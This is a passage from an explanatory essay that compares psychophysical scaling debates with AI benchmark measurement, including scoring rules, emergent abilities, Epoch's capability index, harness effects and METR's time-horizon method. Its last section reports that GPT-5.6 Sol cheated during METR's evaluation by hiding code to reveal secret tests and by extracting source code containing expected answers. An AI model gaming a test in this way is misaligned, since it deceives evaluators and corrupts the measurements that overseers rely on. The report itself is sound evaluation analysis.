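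Luce's theory also predicts commutativity across senses. *About cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production* describes this prediction as a test of Stevens' assumption that one scale of intensity underlies both loudness and brightness. An observer might make a light twice as intense as a tone and then a second tone three times as intense as the light, or use the two factors in the other order. If commutativity holds, the second tone will be the same either way. This result would support a shared scale, but raising loudness, brightness and W to the same power would again leave every prediction unchanged.

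Narens concluded that pairing number words with the ratios they name is "probably of little value for basic psychophysics", though it may help people communicate about intensity in applied work. He thought that data from ratio instructions were still useful if researchers analysed them without assuming that "twice" means 2. This seems right, because listeners' judgements in the experiments are orderly enough to support a theory, but only one that includes a response function.

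### Reconciling Fechner and Stevens

In 1989, Lester Krueger proposed a compromise between Fechner's law and Stevens' law. He agreed with Fechner that all just noticeable differences within a sense feel equally large, and with Stevens that sensation grows roughly as a power of intensity. He also thought that people spread their numbers too widely in magnitude estimation, which made Stevens' exponents too high. Correcting for this would bring the exponents close to the lower ones from category ratings.

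Adding up just noticeable differences as equal steps of sensation gives a total proportional to Sⁿ only if the just noticeable difference is ΔS = cS¹⁻ⁿ, instead of cS as in Weber's law. For loudness, an exponent of 0.15 for energy, half of Stevens' 0.3, would require Weber's fraction to shrink by a factor of about 8 over a range of 60 decibels. Experimenters can check this without asking people to give numbers. The prediction is hard to meet for the many stimuli that follow Weber's law closely, and it still depends on Fechner's assumption that these steps are equal.

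*A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* replaces this assumption with a general form of Brentano's law:

ΔL / (L + L₀) = θ ΔI / (I + cI₀),

where L is loudness, I is sound intensity, θ is the exponent and the remaining terms are constants that matter mainly for faint sounds. Far above threshold, if Weber's law holds, a just noticeable difference therefore adds a constant *proportion* of loudness, which leads to a power law with exponent θ. The theory relates loudness to just noticeable differences in several situations, including hearing through cochlear implants and hearing one sound while another masks it. Its success is useful evidence about hearing, but Krueger also derived a power law from just noticeable differences after assuming that they add constant amounts. The shape of the curve therefore does not show which assumption about their size is right.

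### Adding noise to the internal scale

Recent models explain discrimination by the noise in a person's internal response as well as its average size. In Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, a stimulus of intensity S produces an internal response that varies from trial to trial, with average μ(S) and standard deviation σ(S). Sensitivity to a small change is

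D(S) = μ′(S) / σ(S),

where μ′(S) is the rate at which the average response rises with the stimulus. People notice a change more easily if it moves the average response further, and less easily if the response is noisy. Under Weber's law, D(S) is proportional to 1/S, but many combinations of average and noise give that result.

| Average internal response | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
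| log S | Constant |
| S | Proportional to S |
| (log S + c)² | Square root of the average response |
| Sⁿ, for any positive n | Proportional to Sⁿ |

Threshold experiments alone therefore cannot identify the internal scale. Zhou and colleagues add the assumption that people's average ratings reveal the average internal response, μ(S), up to a scale factor. If ratings follow Sⁿ, the slope μ′(S) is nSⁿ⁻¹. Under Weber's law, sensitivity is proportional to 1/S, and dividing the slope by sensitivity gives a noise level proportional to Sⁿ, and so to the average response. Weber's law and Stevens' law can then both hold for any exponent n. This explanation predicts that the scatter in people's ratings should grow in proportion to their average, which is roughly what Green and Luce found for loudness.

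Zhou and colleagues tested a more general version on published data for sweetness, saltiness, the loudness of noise, the loudness of a 1,000-hertz tone and visual contrast. They fitted a flexible form of Weber's law to the discrimination thresholds. They then assumed a relation between noise variance (σ²) and average response (μ) that neuroscientists have found in nerve cells, σ² = μ + g²μ², and used it to predict the ratings. The predictions were close for all five attributes, and simpler noise models did worse in many cases.

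This is an achievement because data from one task constrained the predictions for another. But the test was not entirely independent, because Zhou and colleagues chose an integration constant, a scale factor and g to fit the ratings. Estimating g from nerve cells or from another task would be a stricter test.

The two-stage problem also applies to this framework. Suppose that the internal response is logarithmic with constant noise, as Fechner might have expected, and that the person reports the exponential of it. If the noise is normally distributed, the average report is exactly proportional to Sⁿ, and the standard deviation of the reports is proportional to their average. Discrimination is unaffected, because the person converts the response into a number only afterwards. This person would produce the same thresholds, average ratings and scatter as someone whose internal response really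 follows a power law. Choosing Stevens' scale therefore depends on assuming that ratings faithfully reflect the internal response.

Later studies have collected both kinds of data from the same people. In *An internal representation of contrast based on magnitude estimation compatible with discrimination*, five participants estimated the contrast of images and discriminated between contrasts. The study took the average estimate as μ and the scatter of the estimates as σ, to test whether the slope of μ divided by σ predicts discrimination. According to the title, the two tasks were compatible. Rodríguez-Arribas, López-Moliner and Linares (2025) continued this work in *Characterizing the internal representation of contrast through magnitude estimation*.

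Agreement between the estimation and discrimination tasks supports the idea that they use the same internal response, but it provides little evidence about whether the estimates reflect that response faithfully. If an observer applies a smooth response function to an internal response with fairly small noise, the function multiplies the slope and the noise by the same factor at each intensity. Their ratio stays the same, so the estimates will predict discrimination under many response functions.

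Visual illusions could provide a different kind of test, because appearance changes while the light from the object stays the same. Toledo Cohen (2025) applied the framework of Zhou and colleagues to White's illusion, in which identical grey patches look lighter or darker depending on the stripes around them. If apparent lightness and discrimination change together as the framework predicts, the shift in lightness is less likely to come only from how people choose their numbers. But the exact size of the shift would still depend on the response function.

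### Validating one measure with another

Perceived magnitudes are private, as *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* points out, so researchers must infer them from behaviour. To check whether magnitude estimates measure loudness, they need another measure of loudness, which needs checking too. Michele Luchetti's article *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* examines this circularity in Fechner's work. Fechner could not independently verify that his procedures measured sensation, so he relied partly on the idealised assumption that people share the same physiology.

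Luchetti thinks measurement is possible despite the circle. In his view, Fechner's scale can count as a successful first step in a longer process of gradually improving a measure by fitting it together with other measures and theories. Thermometry developed roughly this way. Nobody could check that mercury expands evenly with temperature without already having a thermometer, but people could compare mercury with air and other substances, and later connect their readings to a theory of heat.

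The comparison with thermometers gives some support to Stevens' programme, but it also shows where his evidence was weak. Mercury and air thermometers set to agree at freezing and boiling can still disagree in between, so it is informative when they agree there. But cross-modality matches will agree with one another under any common function g, no matter how strongly g distorts the scale, so their agreement does not show that the scale is undistorted.

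## How scoring rules shape AI benchmark trends

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The AI system produces an output, and the scoring rule converts it into a number, just as an observer's response function converts a sensation into a number in a magnitude estimation experiment. Like the response function, the scoring rule can bend or steepen a trend.

AI researchers have an advantage over Stevens because a benchmark's designers write down its scoring rule, whereas nobody can observe a listener's response function. Researchers can also store a system's outputs and score them again under another rule, which Stevens could not do with his listeners' sensations.

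### All-or-nothing and partial credit

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If the scoring rule gives credit only when every step is right, the average score is p²⁰. If it gives 1/20 of the credit for each correct step, the average score is p.

| Step accuracy | All-or-nothing score | Steps right, out of 20 | Steps wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
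| 0.80 | 0.01 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 19.8 | 0.2 |

Someone who saw only the all-or-nothing scores might think the system had suddenly learned the task, although its step accuracy rose steadily. The all-or-nothing score is itself a power function of step accuracy, with an exponent equal to the number of steps. With 5 steps instead of 20, accuracies of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give scores that are much closer together: 0.59, 0.77 and 0.95.

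Partial credit isn't the true scale either. Step accuracy rises by 5 percentage points from 0.90 to 0.95 and by 4 from 0.95 to 0.99, which looks like a slight slowdown. But the number of errors falls by half in the first interval and by 80% in the second, which looks like an acceleration. The best rule depends on what people want to know. The all-or-nothing score is more useful if one wrong step ruins the result, but the number of errors matters more if a person will correct the output.

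### Sudden abilities in language models

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the early 2020s, several groups reported that these models acquire some abilities abruptly as they get bigger. Researchers called these emergent abilities and worried that a larger model might gain a dangerous one without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules had produced many of these jumps. Their explanation starts from a power law. Let N be the number of parameters in a model (the values it adjusts during training), and suppose that its average prediction error per token, called the cross-entropy loss, is

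loss = (N/c)ᵅ,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so bigger models have a lower loss. The chance of getting one token right is exp(−loss), and the chance of getting L tokens right is roughly exp(−L × loss). For example, let the loss halve with every tenfold increase in size, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The chance of producing a correct 20-token answer then goes from 0.0003 to 0.02, 0.14 and 0.37. On a graph, the two smaller models would look incapable of the task.

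Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of scoring rules on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer was four or five digits long, the share of exactly correct answers jumped at the largest model sizes. They then scored the same stored outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

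Small test sets made the jumps look sharper. A test of 100 problems cannot distinguish an accuracy of 0.1 per cent from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems and found that even the smallest models performed above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, using another researcher's list of claimed emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of the claims involved one of two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. If a model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.45 to 0.55 on a two-option question, its score under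 this rule rises from 0 to 1, while its squared error, known as the Brier score, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

BIG-Bench also has enough combinations of task, scoring rule and model family for some to show a jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues counted at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but these counts multiply to about 88,000.

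The most direct evidence comes from jumps that researchers created on purpose. Image-compressing networks improved smoothly with size when the researchers measured the average squared error of the reconstructed images. When they instead counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. Baird and colleagues had done something similar with people, producing a range of exponents from the same ten lines.

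Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gave a more specific reply. The study tracked models' scores on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, during training and compared them with the models' loss. Accuracy began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold. The same threshold appeared in two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, even though the Brier score had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results.

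Later work has not settled the matter. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and takes them as evidence of a real reorganisation inside the models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail rule but gradually under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends both on whether the score is continuous and on how it relates to mastery of the task. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

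Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that a jump in exact-match accuracy is poor evidence of a jump inside the model. But if the jump disappears under another scoring rule, that is also weak evidence that the model improved smoothly, because some rescaling can straighten any continuous rising curve. Researchers need a reason for preferring one rule other than the shape of the curve it produces. The simultaneous jumps in small models avoid part of this problem, because a single rescaling is less likely to explain sudden changes in several different measures.

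### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. Weak systems all score near 0 per cent and strong ones near 100, so researchers who want a long trend have to join several benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks with the equation

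score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped curve on the right is the link function, which converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. A model scores 50 per cent when C equals D. Only the scores go into the fit, and a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that reproduce them best.

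The slope shows how quickly a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes a newer Bayesian version with the same link function, compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points on the index to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 per cent. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points.

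The equation does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Stretching the scale unevenly also leaves the predictions unchanged, provided the link changes to match. Suppose a new scale assigns 1 to a model at 130 on the index and doubles the number for every 10 points. If A is a model's capability on the new scale and B is the benchmark's difficulty, the same equation becomes

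score = Aᵃ / (Aᵃ + Bᵃ),

where a is the benchmark's slope in the new units, about 1.15 for WeirdML.

| Capability on the index | Capability on the doubling scale | Expected WeirdML score on either scale |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | 23% |
| 140 | 2 | 39% |
| 150 | 4 | 59% |
| 160 | 8 | 76% |

The three steps are equal on the index, but on the doubling scale the last is four times as large as the first. No benchmark result can show which description is right, because both predict the same scores. The index uses the difference between capability and difficulty, and the doubling scale uses their ratio. Psychologists faced the same choice between Fechner's equal differences and Stevens' equal ratios.

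### Which claims survive a stretched scale

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. These two figures depend on the scale in different ways.

| Claim | New zero and unit | Stretched scale with a matching link |
|---|---|---|
| One model ranks above another | Holds | Holds |
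| A given model should score 59% on WeirdML | Holds | Holds |
| The frontier has risen about 15 points a year | Fails | Fails |
| Progress has been 90% faster since April 2024 | Holds | Fails |

The figure of 15 points a year depends on placing the two reference models 20 points apart. If Epoch AI had placed them 40 points apart, the same models would have improved by 30 points a year. The 90 per cent figure is a ratio of two slopes, so changing the unit doesn't affect it, but stretching or compressing only part of the scale can remove the difference between the slopes. In the earlier fit, Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Dividing every distance above the April 2024 frontier by 1.95, for both models and benchmarks, would make the trend a single straight line. Every expected score would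 stay the same if the link functions were adjusted to match.

Epoch AI agrees in its *FAQ* that absolute slopes are meaningless, but says that relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. It describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This comparison requires an interval scale, and the equal intervals come from the choice of link function. Epoch AI also notes that, when the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, another measure of AI capability. Under that relationship, linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

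The acceleration is somewhat uncertain even on the original scale. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, they still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. The 1.95-fold change in the real data was also just below the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration. When they added sparser data from before 2023, the change was about 1.7-fold.

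Conclusions about the direction of an effect are safer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, tests several hypotheses using gaps between models on Epoch AI's index, and its main results include the sign of each effect. The signs for the first two hypotheses stayed the same under an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which could be substituted for 55 per cent of the 18,574 papers.

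### Whether a good fit supports the chosen link

A defender of the index can reply that the logistic link is more than a convention because it has to fit the data. The same curve, shifted and stretched horizontally, must describe both easy and hard benchmarks. Most ways of rescaling the index would give the benchmarks differently shaped curves. This requirement resembles the tests that Luce and Tukey's theory requires, with capability and difficulty as the two properties. The link should also predict scores that were not used to fit it.

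The index does reasonably well on these tests. Ho and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the equation to nine tenths of the data and predicts the rest. The predictions explained 86 per cent of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also removed benchmarks at random 100 times and refitted the scale each time. The estimated rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, so the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks.

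However, Ho and colleagues also tried a link that rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent and is flat at either end. It fit the data about as well as the logistic link, explaining 87 per cent of the variance. Under the straight-line link, an improvement from 80 to 95 per cent on a benchmark counts for half as much capability as one from 50 to 80. Under the logistic link, it counts for slightly more. The two links therefore differ by a factor of more than two in the relative size they give the same gain.

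The separate slopes also make the test less demanding. If the index stretches one part of the true scale, the fit can partly compensate by giving the benchmarks there shallower slopes. A harder test of the link would be to use a few results on a new benchmark to estimate its difficulty and slope, then predict the rest. Success would be evidence that the scale is not badly distorted, but it would not show whether the index or the doubling scale is correct, since a single family of curves fits every benchmark on both.

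### One model under two harnesses

Benchmark results also depend on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and manages the information it keeps between steps. Unlike a scoring rule, a harness affects what the model does, so researchers have to rerun the test to measure its effect.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model under two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The headline scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, but they came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The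 full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing only the harness shifts the score by 36 points. The harness also affects how much reasoning appears to help. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than 1 point with the Provider Adapter, where scores are already too close to 100 per cent to rise much.

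Mixing harnesses can badly distort a trend. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best was 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect when Sol retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. Neither harness gives a definitive score, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it.

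### AI models as graders

Many tasks, such as writing a summary, have no single right answer, so researchers often use another AI model to rate the output. The scoring rule is then only partly written down. The instructions may specify a scale from 0 to 10, but what earns a 7 depends on the grading model, so the response function is again unknown.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of the scale affects ratings. Six AI models rated 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All three scales allowed fractions, so a grader could express the same judgement as 3.5, 7 or 70. The researchers converted every rating to a range of 0 to 1 and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the ratings agree exactly and falls as they diverge.

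Agreement across the three scales was high for tasks with fairly clear criteria, averaging 0.95 for judging whether text was toxic and 0.96 for moral choices. For open-ended answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, it averaged only 0.74, and individual graders ranged from 0.48 for the small Mistral model to 0.87 for Llama. Some of this disagreement may be random, because the graders ran at a setting that lets their answers vary between attempts. Repeated ratings on a single scale would show how much of it is random.

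Twelve graduate students also rated 150 of the items on all three scales. The average ratings of the people and the AI models agreed best on the 0–5 scale.

| Scale | Agreement among people | Agreement among AI models | Agreement between people and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The difference between 0–5 and 0–100 is too small to matter much with 150 items. The lower figure for 0–10 may come more from the people than from the AI models, which agreed with one another best on that scale. Agreement among the six male students fell to 0.84 on the 0–10 scale, from about 0.90 on the other two, while agreement among the six female students hardly changed. The best scale also varied by task, with 0–10 best for MT-Bench and 0–100 best for judging how similar two sentences were.

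These experiments are the closest AI counterpart to the ones that changed the range of numbers available to human observers, but they address a narrower question. A low correlation shows that a grader's ratings changed with the scale, but it doesn't show whether the grader spread good and bad answers further apart. To find the equivalent of a change in exponent, researchers would need to plot ratings on one scale against ratings on another and see whether the line bends. This is easier with AI graders than it was with people, because an experimenter can have a grader rate the same stored answer on every scale, each time in a new conversation without access to its earlier ratings.

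## How measurement choices set the growth rate of AI task length

Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so the Epoch Capabilities Index depends heavily on its link function. The research non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) instead reports AI progress in hours. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. When METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against models' release dates, the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has grown exponentially. People often quote the horizon's doubling time as the speed of AI progress, much as psychologists quoted an exponent for each sense.

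### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes 3 seconds to do one of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, and 8 hours to do one of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

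Skilled professionals first attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there were none. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a scoring rule marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit that model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)ᵝ, which is a power function of task length.

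The last step is to fit a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

An AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50 per cent horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone. METR (2026) corrected that misreading in a note on the method's limitations.

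### Choosing 50 or 80 per cent

Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × ((1 − p)/p)¹ᐟᵝ.

At 80 per cent, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so the horizon is h divided by 4¹ᐟᵝ. If every model has the same β, changing the threshold from 50 to 80 per cent divides every horizon by the same number. The line on the graph moves down but keeps its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. If β differs between older and newer models, the doubling time changes. The table shows both cases for two invented models released a year apart.

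| Measure | Earlier model | Later model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 30 minutes | 240 minutes | 122 days |
| 80% horizon, 5 times shorter for both | 6 minutes | 48 minutes | 122 days |
| 80% horizon, 5 times shorter for the earlier model and 11 times for the later | 6 minutes | 22 minutes | 196 days |

In the 2025 data, the choice of success threshold hardly affected the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, but doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate. The gap was wider for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a factor of about 11. That corresponds to a β of 0.58, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by only 1.5.

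The wider gap may come partly from the fitting. METR (2026) tested how modelling choices affect the results, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. The model's 80 per cent horizon is about 10 times shorter than this when the model is fitted with its own slope, and about 5 times shorter when all models share one slope. The shared slope better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. If it is right, choosing 80 per cent instead of 50 doesn't affect the doubling time.

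Separate slopes cause trouble because AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. This raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although a measure of ability should not go down when a model does better.

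### Human time as a scale of difficulty

The method uses human time to measure how difficult a task is for an AI. Suppose instead that difficulty grows as the 0.8 power of human time, so that a task ten times as long is only 6.3 times as difficult. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every 120 days, after d days it is h₀ × 2ᵈᐟ¹²⁰. The difficulty of a task of that length is

(h₀ × 2ᵈᐟ¹²⁰)⁰·⁸ = h₀⁰·⁸ × 2ᵈᐟ¹⁵⁰.

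Growth is still exponential, but the doubling time is now 150 days. Both versions predict the same success rates, because dividing β by 0.8 makes up for the change. We therefore can't tell from the AI results which doubling time is right. Nor can we tell from observers' numbers which of Stevens' exponents are right if those numbers form only a logarithmic interval scale.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from open-source software. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified but only 6-fold on METR's tasks.

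Task length was measured differently in the two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, whereas METR timed contractors who were new to it. METR's contractors tried six of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Annotators' category | Midpoint of the annotators' estimate | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|
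| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

From the first row to the second, the annotators' time grows by a factor of 31 but the contractors' time by a factor of only 4. Between these points, contractor time grows as roughly the 0.4 power of annotator time (log 4 / log 31). At that power, a doubling time of 70 days measured in annotator time would become about 170 days in contractor time, which is more than enough to account for the difference between the benchmarks. Six tasks are too few to trust the exact power, but the choice of whom to time can clearly change the growth rate by a factor of two.

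If contractors were slower than experienced engineers by the same factor on every task, only the height of the line would change. In another test by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. The AI models' results on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

The relation between human time and difficulty may not follow a single power law either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results as well as its human time, and fitted a flexible curve relating the two. With human time on a logarithmic axis, the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. They concluded that increasing the horizon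 from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

That comparison of sizes depends partly on the logistic link, which sets the scale of difficulty. The flat part of the curve is more certain, because if AI models do about as well on 20-minute tasks as on 3-minute tasks, the two are about equally difficult however one stretches the scale. On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, the flexible curve also predicted results on left-out tasks better than a straight line did, mainly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

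In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth in METR's time horizons. After a linear rescaling, their estimates of the models' general ability match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), a closer match than the one with their own corrected time horizons. They suggest that METR's line may inadvertently track general ability instead of the length of task a model can do.

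### New tasks and other curves

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, expanding its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR re-estimated 14 models and kept the old estimates for pre-2023 models. The new tasks shortened the estimated recent doubling times by about a fifth.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
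| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the new horizons were within the old confidence intervals, but the changes made the trend line steeper because some older models' horizons fell while some newer models' rose. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent and Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent, to 320 minutes. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

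In early March 2026, METR removed a penalty for steep curves that its fitting software had mistakenly included, which cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Later that month, METR analysed other defensible choices, most of which reduced the horizons further.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
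| Dropping tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The last correction is needed because the recorded times are noisy. About one in five human attempts differs from METR's estimate of the task's true length by more than a factor of three. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

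These errors affect a growth rate less than they affect any single horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Those two points alone give a doubling time of about 142 days. Cutting the 12 hours by 35 per cent lengthens the doubling time only to 155 days. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and those limits give doubling times of 171 and 107 days.

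Forecasts of AI task length depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting horizon. Starting from o1's 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay this by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. Because the choice of difficulty scale can change the growth rate, it can affect a forecast more than a large error in every horizon.

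The recent part of the trend line is the least certain because the suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, and METR has human completion times for just five of those. The Decoder reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. A strong model fails so few of these tasks that little data constrains the upper end of its curve. METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated in a February progress report, and in May it added a warning to its graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

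### Scoring a model that cheats

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a scoring rule can matter near that limit. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

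| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same set of runs. That difference is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

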